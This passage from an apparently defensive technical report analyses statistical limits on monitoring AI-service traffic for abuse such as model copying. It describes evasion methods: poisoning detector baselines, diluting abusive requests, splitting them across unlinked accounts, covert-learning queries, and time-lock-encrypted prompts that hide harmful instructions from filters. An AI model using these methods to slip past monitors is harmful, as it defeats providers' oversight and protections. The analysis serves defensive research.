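They also show that these failures occur only when the contaminating records lie near a low-dimensional subspace, such as a line or a plane through the centre. If the hostile records do not concentrate near any subspace of fewer than r dimensions, Tyler's estimate withstands them up to a share of r/d of the data. To break it with records spread over at least 100 of 1,024 dimensions, an attacker would need to control almost 10% of the data. This gives a provider little protection, because the attacker chooses how to spread the records. Prompts written from a single template might lie near a low-dimensional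 subspace without any special effort.

### The minimum covariance determinant

Rousseeuw introduced a more robust method, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), in 1984. It searches for the h records, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of an ellipsoid fitted to the records, so the method finds the most compact group of that size. The detector then uses the mean of those records and a rescaled version of their covariance.

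*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) demonstrates the MCD on 59 Italian wines with measurements of 13 constituents. Seven wines clearly stood out with the MCD, but the classical Mahalanobis distance flagged none of them.

At its most robust setting, the MCD has a breakdown point of ⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n for n records with d features. With 1,024 features, that is 49.9% for a million accounts and 40% for 5,120 accounts, or five per feature. Hubert and colleagues advise having more than five records per feature, and the method does not work with two or fewer. A provider that keeps a separate baseline for each group of 1,000 customers therefore can't use it with 1,024 features.

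These breakdown points assume that few records lie on the same flat surface, but in real account data many often do. For example, one of ten features might be the number of images attached, which could be zero for 450 of 1,000 accounts, putting all 450 on one flat surface. If enough other accounts join them, the most compact half of the data is flat, the determinant of its covariance matrix is zero, and the detector can no longer divide by the spread. The formula from Hubert and colleagues gives a breakdown point of 5.5% in this case, instead of 49.5%. The MAD has the same weakness when many accounts share one value.

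Computing the MCD exactly means checking every possible subset of h records. Sixty records have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ subsets of 30, so in practice everyone uses an approximation. The usual one, FastMCD, works as follows:

1. Draw d + 1 records at random and calculate their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the distance of every record from that mean, and keep the h closest.
3. Recalculate the mean and covariance from those h records, and repeat step 2. The determinant can never rise from one round to the next, so the process eventually stops.
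4. Repeat from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

Each run can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) attributes this to the algorithm's greedy search. Each run starts from a random draw of records, and more features require a larger draw, which is less likely to be free of hostile records. If 10% of records are hostile, a draw of 11 records (for ten features) has none 31% of the time. For 1,024 features, the draw has 1,025 records and the chance falls to about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Even if only 1% of records are hostile, the chance with 1,024 features is about 1 in 30,000. A run that starts with hostile records can still reach the right answer, but this isn't guaranteed. Hubert and colleagues describe a later version, DetMCD,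 that replaces the random draws with six fixed starting estimates. It runs faster and is less sensitive to hostile records concentrated at a single point.

*Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection* (2015) calls the MCD untenable at as few as 500 features, because the computation needed to invert a covariance matrix grows with the cube of the number of features. This seems too pessimistic for current hardware. Inverting a matrix for 1,024 features takes on the order of a billion operations, which a modern processor can do in about a second or less. Calculating the covariance matrix from a million accounts takes about a thousand times as many operations, and the MCD search repeats that calculation many times.

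A regularised version of the MCD blends the covariance of each subset with a fixed target matrix, so the determinant never reaches zero. *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (2017) reports that this version keeps the good breakdown properties of the original and works when there are more features than records. According to Hubert and colleagues, it performs well in simulations with 1,000 features. The choice of target matters more as the number of records falls, because the data then contribute less to the estimate.

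### From robust estimates to masking and false alarms

The breakdown point of the estimates affects the detector built on them. In *The masking breakdown point of multivariate outlier identification rules*, Becker and Gather (1997) extended Davies and Gather's work on one-feature detection rules to many features and studied how the estimates' breakdown points affect masking. Their later paper, *The largest nonidentifiable outlier*, summarises the result as showing that estimates with a high breakdown point protect well against masking breakdown. On this view, the MCD is a much safer basis for a detector than an M-estimate that can fail at 0.1%.

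However, Becker and Gather (1998) found in *The maximum asymptotic bias of outlier identifiers* that high-breakdown estimates are not enough to bound a rule's maximum asymptotic bias, the worst distortion that contamination can cause in very large samples. The rule's bias depends on the biases of the estimates it uses, so a provider has to check those as well.

Robust distances can also produce too many false alarms. Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011), in *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, criticise the common practice of testing every record separately at a level such as 2.5%. The actual false positive rate is often higher than that, because the usual cut-off comes from a chi-square distribution that fits robust distances poorly, especially with many features. They give the example of European trade data, where investigators look for fraud among hundreds of transactions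 in each of thousands of markets, and too many false signals would make the work impractical. They recommend cut-offs that account for the number of tests and the true distribution of the distances, which analysts can estimate by simulation.

A large hostile group causes the opposite error. Rocke and Woodruff describe a sample with 20 features, 600 honest records and 400 hostile ones, and assume that the detector has recovered the shape of the honest data. The detector still has to set the scale, which it usually does by matching the median distance to its theoretical value. But the 500th of the 1,000 distances belongs to a record five-sixths of the way through the honest ones, so all the honest distances come out 14% too small. Many clear outliers then fall under the cut-off. Rocke and Woodruff correct this by recalculating the mean and covariance from the records that pass the first test,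 and then testing again.

### A 5-standard-deviation shift among 1,024 features

Evasion remains a problem even when the provider has a perfect baseline. Suppose the provider knows that its 1,024 features are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary straight-line distance from the centre. An honest record's squared distance is the sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. The distance is therefore about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost no honest records lie near the centre, even though each feature's most likely values are close to zero.

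If an abusive account's typical position is 5 standard deviations from the centre in one direction, its expected squared distance is 1,024 + 25 = 1,049, and its distance is about 32.4. The shift adds only 0.4 to the distance, roughly half the normal variation. If the provider sets the threshold at about 34.0, so that 0.27% of honest accounts exceed it, the detector catches about 1.4% of such abusive accounts. A rule that measured only the affected direction would catch 98% of them at the same false positive rate. A detector using overall distance would need a shift of about 11 standard deviations to catch half.

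The affected direction can combine many features. A shift of 0.16 standard deviations in each of the 1,024 features also has a Euclidean length of about 5 standard deviations, and rules that test features one at a time would miss it.

Averaging over accounts recovers much of the lost signal if the provider knows which accounts belong together. The average of ten honest accounts has a squared distance of about 102, give or take 4.5. If all ten are shifted by 5 in the same direction, the squared distance rises by 25, more than five times the normal variation. This calculation doesn't cover how well a working monitor can form such groups by clustering embeddings.

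### How the error grows with the number of features

A detector that measures shifts in particular directions needs an estimate of the centre that is accurate in every direction. An attacker can corrupt that estimate with records that look ordinary by most tests. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes a tight cluster of malicious records about √d from the true mean. Legitimate records are just as far from the mean, so no individual malicious record is far enough away to remove.

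An attacker could build such a cluster with 1,024 features by placing every hostile record 1 standard deviation above average on each feature. Each record's total distance from the average is then 32 standard deviations. If these records make up 10% of the data, they move the mean by 0.1 standard deviations on each feature, for a total shift of 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 standard deviations.

The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each feature separately, does worse. It moves by 0.14 standard deviations on each feature, or 4.5 in total. A detector that flags accounts more than 3 standard deviations from this centre, measured along the line towards the cluster, would flag about 93% of honest accounts and treat an account 4.5 standard deviations out as average.

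In general the error is of order e√d. Some estimates avoid this growth with d by considering every direction at once, such as one that Tukey proposed in 1975, but computing them takes time exponential in d. Anderson and Phillips credit two papers from around 2016 with ending this tradeoff, one by Lai, Rao and Vempala and the other by Diakonikolas and co-authors. For bell-curve data, the new methods run efficiently and have errors of order e√log(1/e) or e√log d. The first doesn't depend on d, and in the second, 1,024 features contribute a factor of about 2.6 instead of 32.

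| Hostile share e | Mean, cluster at distance 32 | Coordinate-wise median, same cluster | e√log(1/e), constant omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 10.2 | 0.25 |

The last column omits a constant factor, so it gives only the order of the error. That factor would have to be around 20 or more to cancel the advantage over the coordinate-wise median in any of these rows.

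### The spectral filter

The method from Diakonikolas and co-authors filters out records along directions in which the variance is suspiciously large. If an attacker shifts a share e of the records by a distance s in some direction, the mean moves by es, and the variance in that direction rises by about e(1 − e)s². A large error in the mean therefore comes with an unusually large variance, which a program can find by calculating the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix (the direction in which the data vary most) and its eigenvalue (the variance in that direction).

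The version that Anderson and Phillips tested has these steps:

1. Choose τ, an upper limit on the share of hostile records.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the data, then find the top eigenvalue.
3. If the eigenvalue is below 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), stop and return the mean. Honest data should have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the extra term allows for contamination too weak to matter much.
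4. Otherwise, reduce each record to its position along the top eigenvector, and measure how far that is from the median position.
5. Compare the share of records beyond each distance with the share that a bell curve would put there. Delete the records beyond the point where there are clearly too many.
6. Go back to step 2 with the remaining records.

In the earlier attack, with 10% of records at distance 32, the variance in the direction of the cluster is about 93. This exceeds the threshold, which is 1.69 when τ is 10%, so the filter continues to step 4. The hostile records lie at 32 along the top eigenvector, while almost all honest ones are within 5 of zero. The filter therefore deletes the whole cluster in one pass, even though overall distance could not separate any hostile record from the honest ones.

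An attacker who knows the threshold is 1.69 can put 10% of the records in a tight group up to about 3 standard deviations away without exceeding it. This moves the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 before. The 0.3 shift would be the same with ten features or ten thousand.

Lai, Rao and Vempala use the covariance matrix differently. Their method first gives less weight to records far from a rough centre, then splits the space into the half of the directions with the most variance and the half with the least. Hostile records can't have moved the mean far in the low-variance half, so the weighted mean is good enough there. The method repeats the process on the high-variance half until one or two dimensions remain, then takes the coordinate-wise median of those. For 1,024 features this takes nine rounds.

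The filter's guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the honest data's covariance is the identity matrix, meaning that every feature has variance 1 and no two features are correlated. Real features need rescaling first, which requires a covariance estimate that the attacker hasn't corrupted. A provider could calculate one from a trusted reference sample like the one Zhang and colleagues proposed for detecting drift. Using the robust method to estimate the covariance would be much harder, since 1,024 features form more than 523,000 pairs.

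The other assumption is a sample size of order d/e². Ignoring the constant, 1,024 features require about 102,000 records at 10% contamination and over 10 million at 1%. Less contamination requires more data because the guaranteed error is smaller, and the sampling error, which is about √(d/n) even for honest records alone, has to shrink to match it. With a million accounts, the sampling error is only 0.03 standard deviations, so falling short of the 10 million required at 1% does little harm, but with 1,000 accounts it is about 1 standard deviation.

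A small sample can also make the filter delete honest records. Chance alone raises the top eigenvalue of n honest bell-curve records to about (1 + √(d/n))². For 1,000 accounts and 1,024 features this is about 4, above the threshold of 1.69, so the filter would start deleting records even without an attack. The same would happen with any sample smaller than about 11,000 accounts.

Anderson and Phillips correct for this by adding a term that depends on √(d/n) to the threshold. They tested a wide range of methods, mostly on synthetic bell-curve data with fewer records than features or not many more. With the corrections, several robust methods typically came close to the error of the ordinary mean of the honest records alone. The most consistent was quantum entropy scoring, a method published in 2019 that is related to the filter. It scores each record along many high-variance directions at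 once. Without contamination, none of the methods improved much on the ordinary mean.

### When most of the records are hostile

When hostile records are the majority, none of these methods can return a single reliable answer because, as with one feature, the attacker can copy the honest pattern. An attacker who controls 80% of the data can make four copies of the honest 20%, each centred somewhere else.

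List-decodable estimation works within this limit by returning a short list of possible centres, at least one of which is close to the true centre. If a share α of the records is honest, the list needs on the order of 1/α entries, or about five when α is 20%. Anderson and Phillips cite Charikar and colleagues (2017) among the early work on this approach.

A provider would face a hostile majority only in a small part of its traffic. Anthropic reported a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which would be a small minority of a million accounts but could outnumber the honest customers in a specialised segment with its own baseline.

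The provider would then have to choose from the list using information from outside the traffic, such as customers whose identity it has verified. A few might be enough. If two candidate centres are 5 standard deviations apart and the data follow a bell curve with known covariance, one randomly chosen verified customer is closer to the right centre 99.4% of the time. When the candidates are closer together, mistakes are more likely but distort the baseline less. A provider with no trusted customers in that segment can't use this method.

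### Whether embeddings of real requests fit the assumptions

An embedding's 1,024 features are usually correlated, and much of their variation may lie in far fewer directions, which can help the provider. If a monitor kept only 50 independent directions, an honest record's distance would be about 7.0, and a shift of 5 within those directions would raise it to about 8.6, an increase of more than twice the normal variation. With all 1,024, the same shift is barely noticeable. The Mahalanobis distance loses this advantage if it uses every direction, because it rescales them all to count equally, even those with very little variation. But if the monitor drops the low-variation directions, it no longer measures shifts in them.

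Many embedding models also scale their vectors to a fixed length. Anderson and Phillips point out that the mean's sampling error depends on the total variance of all the features. For points within a ball of radius 1, that total is at most 1 however many features there are, so the mean can be accurate even with fewer records than features. But the variance of each feature is then far below the 1 that the filter is designed for, so the provider has to rescale the embeddings, which makes small, noisy directions matter again.

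A more serious mismatch is that requests come in topics. All the methods above except list-decodable estimation look for one central cloud of honest records, while embeddings of translation, programming and homework requests probably form several. In *Detection of outliers in multivariate data*, Santos-Pereira and Pires simulated a small version of this problem, with 150 ordinary records from three differently shaped groups and 10 outliers in a tight cluster. In 100 runs with two features and 100 with four, a single Mahalanobis distance missed every outlier, whether it used the classical estimates or the MCD. When they split the data into four clusters with a method that allows for different shapes, then measured distances within each cluster, they found all the outliers in at least 98% of runs. K-means, the clustering method Clio uses, did much worse on these elongated groups.

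Another test used 1,143 handwritten zeros, each described by 16 features. The single robust distance flagged 513 of them, most of which looked normal. The classical distance flagged 106, and the methods that clustered the data first flagged between 95 and 140. The robust estimate increased false alarms here, probably because it used the most compact part of the data as the standard for all of it.

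The spectral filter has a similar weakness. Suppose 5% of a service's customers are honest translation agencies whose records lie 10 standard deviations from everyone else's. They raise the variance in that direction to about 5.8, far above the threshold of 1.69, so the filter starts deleting them from the baseline. The detector may then flag the agencies as anomalies. The filter can't distinguish them from an attacker's cluster of the same size using the covariance alone.

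Anderson and Phillips also tested the robust methods on embeddings from large language models, image models and older word-embedding models. These embeddings need not follow a bell curve. The results were more mixed than on synthetic data, but the corrected methods could still significantly outperform the ordinary mean. This is encouraging for estimating the centre of a single set of related texts. But a monitor also needs the spread and a threshold for each kind of traffic, and an error in either can hide abuse or flag honest customers even if the centre is right.

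## What no detector can learn from traffic alone

Even if a provider knows the exact distribution of legitimate traffic and no attacker has altered its baseline, some abuse can still escape detection because some abusive requests look the same as legitimate ones. How much escapes depends on how far the two kinds of traffic overlap, how much traffic the provider can examine, and how much computing power it has.

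### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between abusive and legitimate traffic is the largest gap, over every set of records a detector could flag, between the share of abusive traffic and the share of legitimate traffic in that set. Those two shares are the detector's recall and false positive rate, so for any detector,

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

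The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, takes the same bound from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart.

Suppose 60% of the requests in a copying campaign ask for complete step-by-step reasoning, compared with 10% of legitimate requests, and the two kinds of request are otherwise identical. The distance is 0.5. A detector that flags every request for reasoning has 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate, which is exactly at the limit.

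The bound is too loose at the low false positive rates needed when abuse is rare. At a false positive rate of 0.009%, it would allow a recall of just over 50%. But in this example, a detector could only reach that false positive rate by flagging a random 0.09% of the requests for reasoning, and its recall would be 0.054%. An alarm multiplies the odds of abuse by at most 6 (60/10), wherever the provider sets the threshold.

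The distance also limits how well a detector can rank records. For a distance D, the chance that a detector scores a random abusive record above a random legitimate one is at most 1/2 + D − D²/2, according to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). That is 87.5% for D = 0.5 and about 55% for D = 0.05, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper also constructs a case that reaches the limit, so no general proof can lower it.

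A similar limit applies to groups of accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) considers copying campaigns spread over accounts that the provider can't link. Suppose a legitimate group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability R will also flag the legitimate group with probability R, so it raises false alarms in at least πR of weeks. If the provider can accept false alarms in a share α of weeks, then R is at most α/π. For example, if a university course looks just like the campaign in one week out of ten and the provider can accept false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

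### Diluting abuse with ordinary requests

An attacker can shrink the distance by mixing abuse with cover traffic. If a share e of an account's requests is abusive and the rest follow the legitimate distribution, the distance per request falls to e times its previous value. At e = 10%, 15% of the account's requests ask for reasoning, compared with 10% of legitimate requests, and the distance is 0.05.

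A single request then reveals almost nothing, but the provider can count over many. In n requests, the account asks for reasoning 0.5en more times than an ordinary account does on average. The ordinary count has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × n), or 0.3√n, so the account's score in standard deviations is about

0.5en / (0.3√n) = 1.67e√n

If the attacker halves e, √n has to double to keep the score the same, so n has to quadruple. The number of requests needed for detection therefore grows as 1/e². These are the approximate numbers for 90% recall at a false positive rate of 0.009%, treating the counts as bell curves:

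| Abusive share of the account's requests | Requests needed for detection | Abusive requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 270 | 54 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 3,800 | 190 |
| 1% | 92,000 | 920 |

No detector could do better than counting here, because the requests differ in only one feature and the count uses all the information in it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that, in the general case, the error of a counting rule falls at least as fast as exp(−nδ²/2), where δ is the distance per sample. Since dilution makes δ proportional to e, a constant multiple of 1/e² requests is always enough.

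Sometimes a detector needs far fewer requests. If some abusive requests are of a kind that legitimate customers never send, a single one proves abuse, and the expected wait for it grows only as 1/e. This favours classifiers trained on known harms.

Dilution is also expensive for the attacker. Halving the share of abusive requests roughly doubles the number that get through before detection, but the attacker pays for four times as many requests in total. An attacker who wants to stay undetected indefinitely has to keep e√n below a fixed limit, so the number of abusive requests, en, can grow only as √n. The same square-root law applies to covert radio. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) proves it for a broad class of noisy channels and points out that a sender can't keep reusing a safe code, because each repetition makes detection more likely. Similarly,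 an attacker can't calculate a safe number of abusive requests for one week and send that many every week.

Khilar quantifies this law using a public log of chatbot conversations, in which about 1.5% of ordinary requests would have been useful to the attacker. A campaign that sent 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks could include about 290 useful ones by matching the ordinary rate, and could hide only about 51 more. The estimate of 51 assumes the provider knows which accounts to watch.

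### Splitting the same traffic over more accounts

Suppose the attacker sends 10,000 requests, 10% of them abusive. If one account sends them all, it scores 16.7 standard deviations, which exceeds any sensible threshold. Ten accounts sending 1,000 requests each score 5.3 on average, a hundred accounts sending 100 each score 1.67, and a thousand accounts sending ten each score 0.53. Splitting the requests evenly across accounts divides the average score per account by the square root of the number of accounts.

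If the provider added up the counts from the right hundred accounts, the total would again be 16.7 standard deviations above normal, so the evidence is still there after splitting. But the provider has to know which hundred accounts to add up. Adding up the whole service doesn't help, because a million accounts that send 100 requests each produce about 10 million requests for reasoning, with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the campaign adds only 500.

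A provider that judges each account separately lets much more abuse through, because the number of abusive requests an account can hide grows with the square root of its traffic. An attacker who splits the same total traffic evenly across 100 accounts can hide ten times as many abusive requests as one who uses a single account.

### Knowing that abuse exists without knowing who is responsible

A provider that can't link the accounts can still look at the scores of all its accounts together. The statistician Yuri Ingster worked out how small a group of slightly unusual scores can be before it becomes undetectable. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, restate his result for n independent scores. Honest scores follow a standard bell curve. A share ε of the scores follows the same curve shifted up by μ. They write

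ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n)

so that β measures how rare the abuse is and r how strong. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary is r = β − 1/2. For rarer abuse it is (1 − √(1 − β))². As n grows, the best possible test becomes perfect above the boundary, while below it every test becomes as bad as guessing.

With 100 abusive accounts in 1,000,000, ε is 1 in 10,000, β is 2/3, and r at the boundary is 1/6. The shift is √(2 × 1/6 × 13.8), or about 2.1 standard deviations.

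Identifying the abusive accounts takes a larger shift. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an account with score x is abusive are about ε × exp(μx − μ²/2). For an account with the typical abusive score, x = μ, the odds are even when μ²/2 = ln(1/ε). If ε is 1 in 10,000, this means μ = √(2 ln 10,000), or about 4.3.

The table shows what happens at three sizes of shift if the provider sets its threshold to catch half of the 100 abusive accounts:

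| Shift of abusive accounts | Honest accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 15,900 | 0.3% |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 3.6% |
| 4.3 | 9 | 85% |

At a shift of 3, the provider can tell that something is wrong but can't identify most of the abusive accounts. About 9 honest accounts in a million score above 4.3, as do about 10 of the 100 abusive accounts. Without any abuse, 19 or more accounts would score that high only about 0.2% of the time. But roughly half of those 19 accounts are honest, and the other 90 abusive accounts are mixed in with far more honest ones at lower scores. The provider could tighten sign-up checks or look for links between the 19. It could also wait for more traffic, since the shift grows with the square root of the number of requests, and twice as many would raise it from 3 to about 4.2.

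The boundary of 2.1 applies as n grows without limit, and a million accounts is too few for it to hold. At a shift of 2.1, fewer than two abusive accounts join the 9 honest ones above 4.3, which is too few to notice, and other cut-offs do little better. A service of this size would need a shift closer to 3 to detect the abuse.

When a tenth of an account's requests are abusive, as in the earlier example, reaching a score of 2.1 takes about 170 requests per account, and reaching 4.3 takes about 660. The attacker who spread 10,000 requests over 100 accounts sent 100 from each, fewer than either score requires.

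#### Higher criticism

The best test for a particular mixture depends on how many accounts are abusive and how far their scores are shifted, which the provider won't know. Donoho and Jin show that a simpler statistic called higher criticism works without this knowledge. John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

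Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels. At each level, it takes the share of scores that are significant, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the standard deviation of that difference. The largest result is the test statistic. Donoho and Jin prove that, as n grows, the test succeeds everywhere above Ingster's boundary.

A provider could instead look only at its highest-scoring account. With 100 abusive accounts in a million, the boundary for this test is a shift of 2.2, almost as good as the best possible, and with about 30 or fewer it equals the optimal boundary. Higher criticism is much better for larger groups with weaker scores. With about 1,000 abusive accounts, the highest-score test still has a boundary of 1.5, while the optimal boundary is zero.

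Higher criticism requires the provider to know the honest distribution precisely in its far tail. If 19 honest accounts in a million scored above 4.3 instead of the 9 that a bell curve predicts, it would report abuse where there was none. It also requires honest accounts to be independent, and students working on the same assignment are not. When Khilar tried higher criticism on real chat traffic with simulated copying campaigns, it caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks and raised false alarms in 7.5% of clean weeks, against a target of 1%.

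An attacker might also give every account the profile of a common type of honest customer, so that no account has an unusual score. The provider could then notice only that there were too many customers of that type. Khilar calculates that if 0.25% of 100,000 accounts are legitimately of that type, normal variation in their number could hide about 14 impostors for twelve weeks. With four times as many accounts in total, it could hide only twice as many impostors.

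### Copying a function with queries that look random

The statistical limits hold even for a detector with unlimited computing power. Cryptography adds cases where the traffic contains the evidence, but no program can extract it in a reasonable time.

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) study a learner who tries to reconstruct a hidden function by querying it while an observer sees every query and answer. They call the learning covert if the observer learns nothing more than it could have learned from some random examples of the function. More exactly, an efficient program given only random examples must be able to fake a record of the queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one.

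Their simplest case is a parity function. It looks at a secret selection of positions in a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. Some answers are wrong at random. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, which means that no efficient program can find the secret positions from noisy answers to random inputs. Cryptographers have used this assumption to build encryption schemes. The learner works as follows:

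1. It asks for the answers to a set of random inputs.
2. It adds up a secret selection of those inputs, bit by bit, and flips a few bits of the result. Under the assumption, this mask looks like random bits to anyone who doesn't know the selection.
3. It adds the mask to the query it really wants to ask and sends the sum, which also looks random.
4. The parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. The learner knows which inputs went into the mask and has their answers, so it can remove the mask's effect and recover the answer to its real query, apart from some noise.

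Under a stronger form of the assumption, the same masking works for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. The noise ruins each individual answer, and the learner has to combine all of them.

This matters for defences that judge customers only by the queries they submit. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) puts three published detectors in this group: PRADA, SEAT and one based on a statistical distance called MMD. Canetti and Karchmer point out that such defences had no rigorous guarantees, and that a covert learner would get past any efficient monitor of this kind.

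The result is much less of a threat to language models than it sounds. The masked queries look like uniformly random inputs, so they blend in only where honest customers also send random inputs. Strings of random characters would stand out in a language model's traffic. The proof covers parities and decision trees, which are far simpler than a language model. It shows that watching queries can't be proven to be enough for every kind of function, but it gives no method for copying a chatbot unnoticed.

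### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that does apply to language models and to prompts that look like ordinary text. It considers a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

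The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the standard example, the solver squares a number t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

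A language model uses random numbers to choose each word it writes. An attacker can have a model write innocent-looking prompts but replace the random numbers with an encrypted harmful instruction and a time-lock puzzle whose solution is the decryption key. Good encryption looks random, so the resulting prompts have practically the same distribution as innocent ones. The receiving model recovers the substituted numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. Solving the puzzle takes t squarings, and a filter without time to do them can judge only the ordinary-looking prompt.

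Unlike with dilution, collecting more of these prompts doesn't help the monitor as long as its total computing time stays below what the puzzle requires. If the attacker shares a secret key with the model, or the model has a public key, a filter that can't break the encryption fails even if it has more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues also construct harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. That theorem applies where harm is hard to judge, since an output that anyone can recognise as harmful is easy to filter.

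The proof's weak point is its assumption that the model can recover hidden numbers from a prompt's wording, solve the puzzle and then obey. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. The argument is a fair warning against claiming that a filter is secure for every possible model, but it is not evidence that any deployed model can be controlled in this way.

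The main theorem also doesn't apply if a provider gives its filter as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a filter this powerful would itself need to be made safe, and that the provider might as well use it in place of the model. That objection is strong if the provider distrusts its own model, but weaker if it trusts the model and is worried about its customers. Even then, the provider would have to pay for the extra computation.

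### What changes when the provider can do more than watch

The total variation bound depends on what the provider observes, so new kinds of information can raise the limit. Adding a feature never reduces the distance between abusive and legitimate records. For example, two groups that send identical requests may still differ in who pays for them.

Linking accounts has a particularly large effect. Take the earlier case of a million accounts in 10,000 groups, with all 100 abusers in one of them. Suppose identity or payment checks produced the groups, and each has 100 accounts. Averaging over a group makes its score ten times as strong as a single account's. The provider still needs a score of 4.3 to find one group among 10,000, but each account in that group now needs to be only 0.43 standard deviations above normal. In the dilution example, detection takes about 660 requests from the whole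 group, compared with 66,000 when the provider can't link the accounts.

A provider that knows some of the accounts in a campaign can sometimes find most of the rest. In one of Khilar's experiments, the provider already knew 30% of the accounts and searched for others whose requests shifted in the same direction, which recovered 96–100% of them. The provider in this experiment also knew the size of the campaign and could set ideal thresholds, so a real search would probably do worse.

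Identity checks help less when the account holder is genuine but the requests come from other people, as with resellers that relay real customers' traffic. If a relay's requests have the same distribution as those of ordinary customers, Khilar's α/π limit applies to any monitor that uses only the requests. It is an open question whether the distributions match, since a relay might mix many people's conversations in one account or forward only the valuable requests, which would give the provider something to detect.

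A detector can also use randomness that the attacker can't see, so the attacker can't work out in advance exactly what it will flag. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies defenders whose flagging rule uses a private string. It constructs a task on which a defender that does extra computation after each input arrives can withstand attackers that defeat every defender with a fixed published model, even one with the same training budget. The task is artificial and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions, but the result shows that a limit on fixed defences need not hold for a defender that can respond to what it receives.

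A provider can prevent copying by altering its outputs, since even a perfectly disguised query is useless to the copier without an accurate answer. In one version of covert learning by Canetti and Karchmer, the learner uses examples it knows to be correct to detect the tampering, but it then stops without obtaining a copy. However, the provider can't tell covert queries from honest ones, so it would have to degrade the answers of honest customers too.

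Adding random noise to answers may also achieve little. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) analyses a server that sometimes returns a random answer, and finds an extraction strategy that needs only a logarithmic factor more queries than it would without the noise. That could mean ten times as many queries where the provider had hoped for a million times as many. The analysis covers simple classifiers, for which a copier can repeat a query and take the most common answer. Long texts have no single correct answer to vote on, so noise may affect the provider and the copier differently there.

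Other active defences leave the answers intact. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making each customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read a reply, with harder puzzles for accounts whose queries seem to have extracted more information. The provider can then respond to an uncertain suspicion by requiring a little more computation, without having to decide whether to ban anyone. But because the difficulty depends on each account's history, an attacker who splits the work over many accounts could keep every puzzle easy.

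## Experiments on detectors trained on poisoned traffic

The limits above apply even to a provider that knows the exact distribution of legitimate traffic. Real providers must keep re-estimating it as customers' habits change, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the baseline. Most experiments on this kind of poisoning used network traffic or email and predate large language models, so they are a better guide to how detectors fail than to how many hostile requests a current provider could withstand.

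### Why a baseline needs updating

In the earlier example, customers average 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 50, and the detector flags anyone above 250. If volumes follow a bell curve, the mean and standard deviation both grow by 5% a month, and the provider never updates the threshold, then ordinary growth raises the false positive rate from about 0.13% to about 22% within a year, making the detector useless even without an attack.

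Updating the baseline fixes this, but the detector can't distinguish changes made by customers from those made by an attacker. The earlier account that grew by a fifth every week went undetected for this reason.

An attacker can shift the baseline faster when the provider computes it from less old data. Suppose the provider averages all the traffic it has ever received. After a year, one more week makes up about 2% of the data, so a week of hostile traffic has little effect. Legitimate changes in usage also affect the average slowly. If every customer permanently doubled their usage at the end of that year, the average would take another year to rise by half of the increase. An average of only the last four weeks would fully reflect the change after four weeks, but an attacker's traffic would also reach its full effect in that time.

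The trusted reference sample that Zhang and colleagues proposed resists poisoning, but it too becomes outdated. The provider has to keep renewing it with traffic from customers it has verified.

### How far an attacker can move the centre

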